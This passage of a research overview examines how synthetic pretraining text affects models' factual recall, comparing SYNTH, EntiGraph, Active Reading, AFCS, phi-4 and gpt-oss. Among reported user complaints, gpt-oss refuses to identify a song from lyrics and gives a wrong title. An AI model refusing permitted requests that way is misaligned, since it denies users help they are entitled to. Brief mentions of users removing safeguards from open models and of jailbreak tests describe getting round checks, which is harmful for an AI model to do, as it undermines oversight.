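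The choice of natural text also favours SYNTH in the PleIAs comparison. One comparison model trained on the same 9 billion tokens of Wikipedia about seventeen times, and the other trained on educational PDFs. Developers normally use a broad, filtered web corpus instead. All three models had similar training budgets, but these exclude the compute used to generate the synthetic text. With a share of that compute included, the SYNTH model took 2,379 GPU-hours, against 945 and 1,019 for the others.

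PleIAs's open-ended tests, where models answer in their own words, provide better evidence. The SYNTH model answered 24.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 10.2% and 13.5% for the web-trained models. These tests don't require models to choose an answer letter, so the lead probably reflects a real difference in how well the models handle questions after so little post-training. The next section covers which facts they can recall. Removing the reasoning passages from SYNTH lowered the open-ended score to 22.0% and barely changed the multiple-choice score, so the habit of reasoning first does not explain the lead.

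The two results are therefore compatible. SYNTH produces a small model that can follow and answer questions without further training, but it is a poor substitute for web text when researchers score a base model's plain-text answers on a broad set of benchmarks. Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens and then post-trained at length, beat the SYNTH model by 4.7 points on the same multiple-choice tests. That is a modest lead for more than 200 times the data, but it shows that a small model can reach this level through the usual pretraining and thorough post-training. Scoring the three PleIAs models on the probability they assign to the full text of each answer would show how much of the 16-point gap reflects differences in knowledge.

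## How does synthetic data change which facts a model knows?

Rewriting source documents can help the student model recall facts it would have missed in the originals, because the generator model states each fact in several ways. Rewriting also loses facts, since generators tend to skip minor details. The choice of source documents limits what the student can learn.

### Memorising a sentence and knowing a fact

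A model can recite a sentence word for word and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this using a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies for 540 passes, until it had memorised them. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

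| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same wording, sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

When each person had only one biography, more than half of the few correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them did.

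To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state partway through a biography. With a model trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the person's employer at about chance level until the word just before the employer. With a model trained on five varied biographies per person, it was almost always right as soon as the name appeared. The first model had tied the employer to all the preceding details together, while the second had tied it to the person. Questions usually give only the name, so only the second model could answer them.

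Adding questions about half of the people to the pretraining text also worked. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. However, four fifths of the training entries were questions, far more than in any normal corpus. Restating the biographies of only some people also improved recall for the rest, so a developer may not need to rewrite every document.

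This is an early result from small models and formulaic text. On the real web, people have already restated well-known facts thousands of times, so rewriting should mainly help with facts that few pages mention. Most later evidence fits that expectation.

A model's storage capacity is a separate limit, which a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A birth date in the invented biographies is one of 67,200 possibilities, so storing it takes about 16 bits, or eight parameters. By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model has room for more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *It's All Training*, the paper on SYNTH, reports in its summary of this work that mixing seven parts junk text with one part useful text cuts capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. Starting each document with the name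 of its website recovers much of the loss, because the model can learn which sites are rich in facts.

Common facts can also crowd out rare ones. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, give the example of a corpus that mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones. A model can get a low loss on that corpus by ignoring the brand and predicting "red" after any mention of shoes. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects from famous to obscure. Its first answer was correct 13% of the time, but the correct answer was among its few most likely answers 32% of the time. Some of those correct answers will be lucky, since a few guesses at a country will often include the right one, but the gap still suggests that the model had stored many facts too weakly to rank them first.

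### Supplying the variety

If a model needs many statements of a fact and the corpus has only one, a generator can write the others. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions about these texts, without access to the texts during the test. Further training on the original texts lowered its score from 39.5% to 38.2%.

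Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write passages about how two or three of them relate. A document with 20 such entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so GPT-4 can write many passages before a request repeats. The researchers produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 for every token of source text, and training on them raised the score to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up the texts while answering, so the training achieved about 80% of the gain from lookup. Repeated paraphrasing, which they stopped at 38 million tokens, improved the score much more slowly.

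Yang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why rearranging the same content helps. Suppose a document links A to B in one place and B to C in another, and a language model memorises only the links it sees written out. It will not know how A relates to C until a generator writes that passage. After $t$ generated passages, the share of all possible links that the student knows is about

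$$\text{Acc}_t \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of links that the source states directly, and $C$ depends on how many more can be reached by following chains of stated links. The links are divided into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the share of links in group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one passage states a given link from that group. Returns diminish because the easy links appear early, leaving mostly links that take many passages to appear. The share never rises above $p + C$, however large $t$ becomes, because in this model the student learns only what follows from the source.

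A real generator also has its own knowledge, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much weaker one, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As the amount of synthetic text increased, accuracy rose at the same rate as with GPT-4, but from a lower level. Using GPT-4 therefore helped, but the benefit of generating more text did not depend on it.

Active Reading leaves the choice of format to the generator. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, ask a model to propose ways of studying a particular document, such as a timeline for a historical period, and then to carry out each one separately. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, using the 3,449 questions that have a Wikipedia source. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on versions of the relevant articles, with about 4 billion generated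 words for each synthetic method:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The original model scored 65.9% when given the article, so recall matched reading on these questions. Recall still fell short of reading on tasks that also required reasoning. On a set of questions about company accounts, the best model trained with Active Reading scored 26.8%, against 44.4% for the original model when given the documents.

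The generated questions and answers included slightly more of the tested facts than the Active Reading text did, but produced lower scores. Lin and colleagues attribute Active Reading's higher scores to its more varied text: its rewrites of the same article shared the fewest word sequences with one another. Using a 70-billion-parameter generator did not improve the 8-billion-parameter student's score (62.3% against 66.3%), which agrees with the previous section's finding that large generators add little.

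These scores come from training on only the articles behind the test questions, about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many articles, recall dropped sharply. They recovered it by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and by mixing in much more text from ordinary pretraining data. They then used the method to generate a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3% and above the 17.1% scored by Llama's 405-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, where the questions are more familiar, its score rose only from 64.3% to 68.5%.

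WikiExpert's extra training used 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as Llama 3's original training. Lin and colleagues compare it with the original Llama model, not with one given the same amount of extra training on plain Wikipedia and web text. WikiExpert is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the smaller experiment, but stronger evidence that the method still works on millions of articles.

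*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a simpler comparison. Moonshot trained an early version of its model on Wikipedia text in three ways and measured SimpleQA accuracy. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rephrased version, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. Ten rephrasings worked best, but a single one produced more than two thirds of the gain. The model may have seen the original wording earlier in its training, in which case even one rephrasing gave it a second version. Moonshot rephrased each corpus at most twice for the final model.

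### What generators leave out

When a model rewrites a page, it can leave out some of the facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent studied this in *AFCS* by running two existing methods on Wikipedia, using WRAP's four prompts and Nemotron-CC's five. They examined 200 facts missing from the rewritten text and found three common kinds. The first was people, organisations and places that an article mentions only in passing. The second was entries in lists and tables, for instance when a generated question asked about an award in general and left out each year's winners. The third was the day and month of a date, when the rewritten text kept only the year.

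Wang and colleagues instead extract facts before generating text. A model extracts individual facts from an article, using separate prompts for prose, tables, lists and numbers, and checks each fact against the sentence it came from. The generator then writes summaries, paraphrases, continuations or questions that must include the given fact. They extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million articles. Nearly half of the facts came from tables, information boxes and lists.

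To measure omissions, they had another model judge whether a sample of facts could be recovered exactly from each method's output:

| Facts in the article | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 82.2% | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| 20–99 | 82.6% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 100 or more | 61.2% | 66.5% | 82.5% |

An article on the history of a football club, with a table of past seasons, might contain 150 facts. At these rates, all the WRAP rewrites together would include about 92 of them, the Nemotron-CC rewrites about 100 and the AFCS text about 124. Most of the missing facts appear on few other pages, so the student has little chance of learning them elsewhere.

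The gap may be somewhat smaller than the table shows. Wang and colleagues report exactly the same WRAP and Nemotron-CC figures for prose-only articles as for all articles, which would be a strange coincidence. If those columns describe only the prose articles, the matching AFCS figure for dense articles is 79.6%, and AFCS leads Nemotron-CC by 13 points instead of 16. The judge was also strict, counting a full date shortened to a year as missing. That seems reasonable for a test of exact knowledge, but it makes ordinary paraphrasing look worse than it would to a casual reader.

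Wang and colleagues then trained two models on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. The smaller was OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the larger had 32 billion parameters.

| Further training on | SimpleQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 32B | PopQA, 7B | PopQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6% | 5.9% | 23.1% | 29.2% |
| Original Wikipedia | 3.9% | 7.0% | 25.2% | 32.0% |
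| WRAP | 4.0% | 7.1% | 25.7% | 32.5% |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.0% | 6.8% | 26.4% | 33.0% |
| AFCS | 5.6% | 9.1% | 29.8% | 37.2% |

The two ordinary rephrasing methods barely beat the original articles. Repetition probably explains why this differs from Moonshot's result. English Wikipedia is about 9 billion tokens long, so training on the original articles covered them only about twice, whereas Moonshot repeated its original text ten times. Rephrasing probably has a clear advantage only when a developer would otherwise repeat the same text many times.

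AFCS helped most with obscure subjects. For those whose Wikipedia pages get 100 to 1,000 views a month, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's PopQA score from 11.6% to 20.6%. For those with more than 10,000 views, the score fell from 50.6% to 49.9%.

Even with AFCS, the smaller model answered 6.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Missing source text explains only part of this low score. Wang and colleagues checked a cleaned-up version of the test and found the answers to 55.5% of its questions in their Wikipedia articles. If the generated text kept 85% of those answers, the overall AFCS rate, it would contain the answers to about 47% of the questions.

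The amount of restatement probably explains much of the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues generated about 2,900 tokens per article, while Lin and colleagues generated about 167,000 for WikiExpert and trained on them four times. The difference in amount may also explain why EntiGraph scored only 3.9% on SimpleQA, close to the untrained model, when Wang and colleagues adapted it to their token budget. EntiGraph's original test used hundreds of generated tokens for each source token, while this one used about two.

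Covering more facts therefore leaves less of the budget for repeating each one. Using only question-and-answer text, Wang and colleagues kept half of the facts and gave each more questions, and the PopQA score fell from 27.0% to 24.8%. When they kept every fact but allowed only one question for each, it fell to 25.7%. A mixture of formats scored higher than any of these, at 29.8%, which again suggests that variety helps.

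Factual text can also help when it is a small part of a larger mixture. In a 100-billion-token mid-training run, replacing 5 billion tokens of general text with AFCS text raised the PopQA score from 23.2% to 26.1%. The average of twelve general benchmarks rose by about one point, though five of the twelve fell. A developer who wants a model that knows obscure facts can therefore make some progress by changing a small share of the training text. Many current models are not built with that aim, including phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which the next section examines.

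### The choice of sources

SYNTH, the Wikipedia-based corpus from PleIAs, shows how strongly source documents limit what a model knows. Of its 58,698 source articles, about 50,000 came from a list of "vital" topics kept by Wikipedia's editors, and PleIAs added 8,698 on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps that appeared in early tests. It used every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the opening summary of the other roughly 40,000 vital ones, so details further down those pages never reached the generator.

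The pipeline has two generators. The first writes about a hundred queries for each passage, with instructions that vary the question type, difficulty, language and imagined user. The second receives the query, the original passage and the most similar passage from another part of the collection, and writes reasoning and an answer. The similar passage lets the generator connect facts that no single article brings together, much as EntiGraph does within one document.

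To measure factual knowledge, PleIAs prompted its models and several others for facts about 500 subjects from the SYNTH articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 split each reply into single claims and compared them with Wikipedia. Precision is the share of supported claims among those that the Wikipedia article either supports or contradicts. In the "supported" column, claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts also count against the model.

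| Model | Main training data | Precision | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron 600M | SYNTH | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Broad mixture | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | SYNTH | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE | Web text | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Broad mixture | 82.9% | 38.3% |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Baguettotron-MoE has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. It trained on 50 billion tokens, while OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion. *It's All Training* describes the SYNTH models as leading on both measures at every size, but the larger models' precision scores are too close to separate. The SYNTH advantage there is in how many specific, checkable facts the model gives.

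All 500 subjects came from articles that the SYNTH models had been trained on extensively, so PleIAs repeated the test on 600 well-written Wikipedia articles outside the collection. Baguettotron-MoE abstained on 67% of these subjects, compared with 20% of the original 500, and its precision when it answered fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE abstained on only 7% and had a precision of 81%.

Baguettotron-MoE's high rate of abstention is useful and partly deliberate, since PleIAs included examples of declining to answer in the corpus. But the model did not always abstain when it lacked knowledge. It attempted about 200 of the 600 subjects, and 38% of its checkable claims about them were false. OLMoE, the web-trained model, attempted almost all 600 and was right more often, because the web covers far more subjects than 58,698 articles do. This makes OLMoE the better source for users whose questions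 are unpredictable.

SYNTH's reasoning passages also contain symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain. Baguettotron-MoE's factual score averaged 0.50 when symbols for certainty outnumbered those for uncertainty, and 0.41 when the reverse was true. The symbols predicted accuracy only weakly in this model, and not at all in the smallest SYNTH model, which has 56 million parameters.

A developer can raise this ceiling by adding sources. PleIAs generated 460 million tokens from telecommunications articles and technical standards, then trained the 600-million-parameter model on them. The model's factual score on the standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. Developers who filter dangerous knowledge out of a corpus rely on the opposite effect, which a later section covers.

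### Whether generators pass on their mistakes

Restating a claim in varied ways should teach it to a model equally well whether it is true or false, because the training loss doesn't depend on truth. Mistakes on natural web pages tend to differ from one author to the next, but a generator that has learned a false claim may repeat it, in several formats, in every document it rewrites on that subject. This would give the student model the varied repetition that makes a claim easy to recall.

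Few studies have directly checked the accuracy of synthetic text, and those checks were small. Yang and colleagues labelled 150 sentences from the EntiGraph corpus by hand. About half expressed opinion or interpretation, and nearly all the others were true. They note that their articles were simple for GPT-4 and that a difficult research paper might produce more errors. In the AFCS pipeline, 94.1% of the facts extracted in a sample of 500 articles were correct and supported by the source.

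Removing the fact-checking step from AFCS hardly changed the student's accuracy, which went from 5.6% to 5.5% on SimpleQA and stayed at 29.8% on PopQA. This suggests that a few unsupported facts do little harm to the learning of true ones. The scores are weaker evidence about whether the student learned the false ones, because both tests count a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so a model that confidently repeated a generator's mistake instead of abstaining would get the same score.

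Errors in REWIRE's output are harder to catch, because Nguyen and colleagues let the generator add its own knowledge. One of their examples starts from a spam page of nonsense sentences around the phrase "insert excel into onenote". The generator turned it into a tidy guide with three methods and numbered steps. None of the steps came from the page, so comparing the guide with the page could not have exposed a mistake in them.

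Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the rewritten pages did harm by comparing models trained with and without them. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over popular misconceptions, and a world-knowledge score averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Model size and training text | TruthfulQA, one correct option | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, filtered web text | 18.5% | 44.0% |
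| 3B, with rewritten pages | 21.3% | 45.7% |
| 7B, filtered web text | 23.4% | 51.3% |
| 7B, with rewritten pages | 26.6% | 54.3% |

All four results improved, so any errors the generator introduced did not outweigh the benefits on these tests. But the gains are weaker evidence about factual accuracy than they look. The TruthfulQA scores are close to what guessing among four or five options would give. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 32.6% to 44.7% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that is one of the seven world-knowledge sets. If the seven sets count equally, MMLU alone produced more than half of the three-point gain, and some of that may come from better handling of multiple-choice questions. Both tests also focus on widely known facts, where a large generator is least likely to be wrong.

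A generator can also distort what a student model learns without inventing anything. Both rewrites in the ferry example dropped the author's doubt about the starting date. A checker that searches the source for 1911 will find it and may well accept the date. The student model is then trained on the date in an FAQ and again in a table, with no sign that it was uncertain.

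## Why do some models reason well but know few facts?

Some models solve competition mathematics but fail on short questions about people, places and events. The best-known examples are phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024, and the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Phi-4 solved 80.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, while GPT-4o, a larger model whose outputs Microsoft used to train phi-4, solved 74.6%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4.

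Critics of phi-4 and gpt-oss blamed synthetic data for the models' weak factual knowledge. Microsoft's experiments partly support this explanation for phi-4. For gpt-oss it is a guess, because OpenAI's description of the pretraining data does not mention synthetic text.

### What Microsoft trained phi-4 on

The first phi models used almost no natural text apart from code. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Microsoft trained phi-1.5 on the 7 billion tokens it had used for phi-1 and about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-style text generated from 20,000 topics. The only natural text was the 6 billion tokens of filtered code in the phi-1 data.

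Microsoft brought web text back in later models. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a 14-billion-parameter model that trained on about 10 trillion tokens:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
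| Code, natural and synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Phi-4's training data is 55% synthetic if rewritten web pages are included, plus an unstated amount of synthetic code. The 40% figure people often give leaves out the rewritten pages.

Abdin and colleagues give two main reasons for using so much synthetic text. First, it is easier to learn from. A person may work out a solution and then write it up with the answer first, but a model that predicts one token at a time cannot produce the answer at that point. The model that writes synthetic text generates each token from the ones before it, so its steps come in an order that another model can follow. Second, synthetic text resembles the replies the model will later write. If a fact appears only in forum posts, a model may assign it a low probability in a chat.

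The researchers also trained a 13-billion-parameter model with no natural web text and compared it with phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter predecessor trained on both synthetic and natural web text. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on the programming test HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on the trivia test TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the TriviaQA score was 7.7 points below phi-3-medium's.

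They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, changing three quarters of the mixture and holding the rest constant. The table gives each result in points above or below the mixture they finally chose:

| What filled the three quarters | TriviaQA | MATH | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | −3.0 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | −3.7 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
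| Synthetic text and natural web pages | +6.9 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| All three equally | +3.3 | −5.4 | −2.2 |

Adding natural web pages to the synthetic text raised the TriviaQA score by almost ten points, while adding rewritten pages did not improve it. This counts against the argument that rewriting makes facts more accessible, although rewritten pages did help in the 13-billion-parameter test. The mixture of synthetic text and natural web pages also matched the final mixture on average. Its main weakness was on HumanEval, where it scored 4.3 points lower, so Microsoft gave up some factual recall for better results on code.

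Phi-4's final training mixture contained enough natural text to avoid most of the loss of factual knowledge. After pretraining, the model scored only 0.7 points below phi-3-medium on TriviaQA.

### Why phi-4 scored 3.0

Most of phi-4's low SimpleQA score comes from post-training. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that the test's grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Phi-4 originally attempted nearly every question, and would make up a name when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player.

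To change this, Abdin and colleagues asked phi-4 each question in a trivia set several times to see how often it was right. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an abstention and an unanswerable variant, such as a question about crossing the Atlantic with Amelia Earhart replaced by an invented person. The researchers then trained phi-4 to answer the questions it usually got right and to abstain on the others, including all the unanswerable ones.

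| SimpleQA result | Before post-training | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Incorrect | 90.0% | 15.8% |
| Not attempted | 3.2% | 81.1% |

Phi-4 gave far fewer false answers, and the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 7% to 16%. The number of correct answers also fell by more than half. Some of those lost answers had been lucky guesses, but the model probably abstains on some facts it could recall.

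Abdin and colleagues call the published 3.0 an F1 score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. But the final model's results would give an F1 of about 5, so 3.0 looks like the percentage of questions answered correctly. Either way, 6.8% better measures what phi-4 had learned. That score is ordinary for a model of its size. Microsoft's table lists Qwen 2.5 14B at 5.4 and the 14-billion-parameter phi-3 at 7.6.

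SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so its scores may not reveal a gap in more popular knowledge. In the Hugging Face discussion *SimpleQA score*, a user replying to frappuccino reported that phi-4 did much worse than Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on a private test of general knowledge. The user thought Microsoft had favoured the subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. This was only one person's test, and it used the final model, so abstention may have lowered the score here too.

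### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models' pretraining data in a few sentences. It mentions trillions of tokens of text, with "a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", and a cutoff of June 2024. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge. The card doesn't list the data's sources or state how much of the data was synthetic.

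Both models are mixtures of experts. OpenAI compared them with o4-mini, one of its proprietary reasoning models, and ran the two factual tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA (questions about people), without web access:

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion | Not given |
| Active parameters per token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | Not given |
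| AIME 2025, competition mathematics, with tools | 98.7% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 6.7% | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA, incorrect | 91.4% | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA, correct | 15.5% | 29.8% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA, incorrect | 53.2% | 49.1% | 36.1% |

Many early users noticed the same weakness, and thezvi collected their reactions in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. One wrote that gpt-oss-120b knew less about the world than a good 32-billion-parameter model. Another, phil111, said that nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's correct SimpleQA answers came from science and academic subjects, and that it had about a tenth of the broad knowledge of Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. By phil111's own figures, those two models score between 10 and 12 on SimpleQA, less than twice gpt-oss-20b's 6.7. The tenfold gap is an impression,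 though gpt-oss-20b could well be weaker on popular culture than its overall score suggests.

Users also complained about refusals. Sherveen Mashayekhi typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to name the song or search for the words. Its reasoning went through other songs and avoided the right one. This looks more like caution about copyright than a safety refusal. It can be mistaken for ignorance, because the model gives a wrong title when it may have learned the right one.

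Other early users were impressed, and one found gpt-oss-120b clearly smarter than Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1. Some of the poor results came from faulty set-ups. On the WeirdML benchmark, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% with one set of hosting companies and 40.2% with another. Faulty hosting cannot explain the SimpleQA scores, because OpenAI measured those itself.

### The argument that gpt-oss is a phi model

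Soon after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Sean Goedecke bet in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* that the company had trained them on synthetic or heavily filtered text. He based this on their high benchmark scores, good knowledge of general science and poor knowledge of popular culture, a pattern he associates with Microsoft's phi models. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the phi series, had also moved to OpenAI at the end of 2024.

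The second half of the argument is about why a developer would choose synthetic text. A company can correct a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Users retrain open models to remove their safeguards, and Goedecke thinks the main reason they do this with small models is erotic role-play. A developer that trains on synthetic text can leave out unwanted material and add as many examples of polite refusal as it likes. On this view, OpenAI needed an open model with good benchmark scores and no scandals, and could accept one that was less useful in practice because it earns its money from closed models.

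Goedecke, who works at Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, claims no inside knowledge. One of the guesses has since proved right, as the later version of the model card, by Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), lists both Bubeck and Yuanzhi Li, another phi-4 author, as contributors. The list is alphabetical and gives no roles, so it doesn't show that either worked on the pretraining data.

The abstract of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions "large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning", which is the closest documentary support for synthetic pretraining. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often synthetic text. But the abstract does not tie distillation to pretraining, and OpenAI may have used it only afterwards.

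Some evidence suggests that GPT-oss's training data also included raw web text. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* infers from the published weights that OpenAI trained on phrases from adult websites. The inference relies on the size of the vector that the model stores for each token, and a commenter objected that many other things affect this size. Even if the inference is right, a few such phrases would show only that the corpus wasn't wholly clean or wholly synthetic. Phi-4's corpus wasn't wholly synthetic either, although Goedecke describes the Phi series that way.

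Phi-4 could solve new problems, at least in a format it had been trained on heavily. Abdin and colleagues tested it on American school mathematics competitions from November 2024, held after they had collected all the training data, and it beat several much larger models. Goedecke's suspicion that phi models do well because Microsoft trained them on benchmark-like problems is therefore only partly fair to phi-4.

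There is less support for the idea that developers chose synthetic data for safety. Abdin and colleagues justify using it because models learn well from it, never because it makes them safer, and they made phi-4 safer in post-training. Its safety results were also mixed. When Microsoft asked models to continue harmful text, phi-4 produced seriously harmful output in 3.6% of cases, compared with 1.3% for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. It did better in simulated attempts to get round its safety training, producing harmful output in 7.3% of cases, compared with 13.0% for Llama and 11.4% for Gemma. For gpt-oss, the documented safety measures are the harm filters and post-training that taught the models to refuse. These could cause the refusals users complained about without any synthetic pretraining text.

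Goedecke's explanation of why gpt-oss knows so few facts is plausible, given OpenAI's staff and the model's scores. The idea that OpenAI chose the training data for safety is a separate guess. Some users quoted by thezvi suggested other motives, such as avoiding copyright claims or protecting ChatGPT sales, and the public evidence does not favour any one of these motives.

### Other explanations for weak recall

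OpenAI attributes the low factual scores to size, and results from the two gpt-oss models support this. The larger one answers two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly, but the two score almost the same on competition mathematics. A small model can learn one method for solving equations and apply it to many problems, but it has to store each birth date separately. Total parameters probably matter more for factual knowledge than active ones, since the larger model has 5.6 times as many in total but only 1.4 times as many active. OpenAI also used almost ten times as much computing time to train it, which must account for some of the difference.

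The factual recall of gpt-oss-120b isn't unusually low for a model of its total size. In Microsoft's tests of late 2024, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 10.2 on SimpleQA and Llama 3.3 70B scored 20.9. gpt-oss-120b scores between them, although it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token and they use all of theirs. The twofold gap between Qwen and Llama, which are nearly equal in size, also shows how much depends on training. Capacity probably isn't the limit even for gpt-oss-20b. At an estimated 2 bits per parameter, it has three times the parameters needed to store English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

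The selection of topics probably explains more. OpenAI prioritised science and code, and a corpus weighted that way mentions actors, songs and local politicians less often. Microsoft had the same problem with phi-4 because its web classifiers favoured pages with scientific keywords, so the researchers built a separate process to bring back pages on arts, history, travel and entertainment. Even then, phi-4's training made only 1.2 passes over the natural web pages, so a fact found on a single page appeared about once, in one wording, unless a synthetic document restated it.

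Distillation could strengthen this bias. If a developer's questions to the larger model are mostly about mathematics and code, the smaller model learns little about anything else, even if the larger model can answer questions on many other subjects. OpenAI has not described its questions, so nobody outside the company can test whether this happened with gpt-oss.

Abstention explains much of phi-4's score but almost none of gpt-oss's. OpenAI's figures imply by subtraction that gpt-oss-120b left 5% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and gpt-oss-20b about 2%. The smaller model guessed on nearly every question and was wrong more than 90% of the time.

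OpenAI also trained both models to use a browser, and notes that looking things up tends to reduce false answers. A developer who expects users to turn on search may care less about stored facts when choosing training data, but teaching a model to search does not remove facts. Search also only partly makes up for missing knowledge. A commenter quoted by thezvi pointed out that a model has to recognise that it doesn't know something before it will look it up, and these models answer confidently when they are wrong.

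### Synthetic text with better recall

Later models show that training on a lot of synthetic text doesn't have to leave a model short of facts. WikiExpert, which Lin and colleagues trained on restated Wikipedia articles, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA with about a fifteenth of the parameters of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 16.8%. WikiExpert started from a Llama model already trained on broad web data, and its further training still included natural text, so its result doesn't show that synthetic text is enough by itself.

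The wholly synthetic models from PleIAs are a stricter test, and they recalled the subjects of their source articles well. *It's All Training* also includes a later phi model, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters. Wikipedia supported 29.5% of Phi-4-mini's claims about the 500 subjects from those articles, against 41.7% for the PleIAs model with 600 million parameters. Phi-4-mini was seldom wrong, but the articles neither supported nor contradicted nearly two thirds of its claims. PleIAs chose the subjects from its own training sources, so the comparison favours its model. It still shows that a small model can learn specific facts from synthetic text if the text's sources contain them and the generator covers them repeatedly.

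Learning to reason also did not displace facts in the 600-million-parameter model. When PleIAs removed the reasoning passages from the model's training text, accuracy on nuclear engineering questions that require reasoning fell by 10 points, while factual recall changed by only half a point.

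## Does synthetic text narrow a model's style?

Model-written text is usually less varied than human writing, and developers now train models on trillions of tokens of it. Researchers have documented this loss of variety in the training text, but they have little evidence on how much pretraining on such text narrows a model's own writing. Post-training, by contrast, clearly makes a model's answers more alike.

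### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measures of variety count words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The ferry ran daily" and "the ferry ran late" contain six word pairs, four of them different, so Distinct-2 is 67%. Self-BLEU measures how much of each text's wording reappears in the others, so a high score means low variety. Researchers also count how many texts open with the same characters and measure how widely the lengths vary. These checks quickly reveal when a generator keeps filling in one template.

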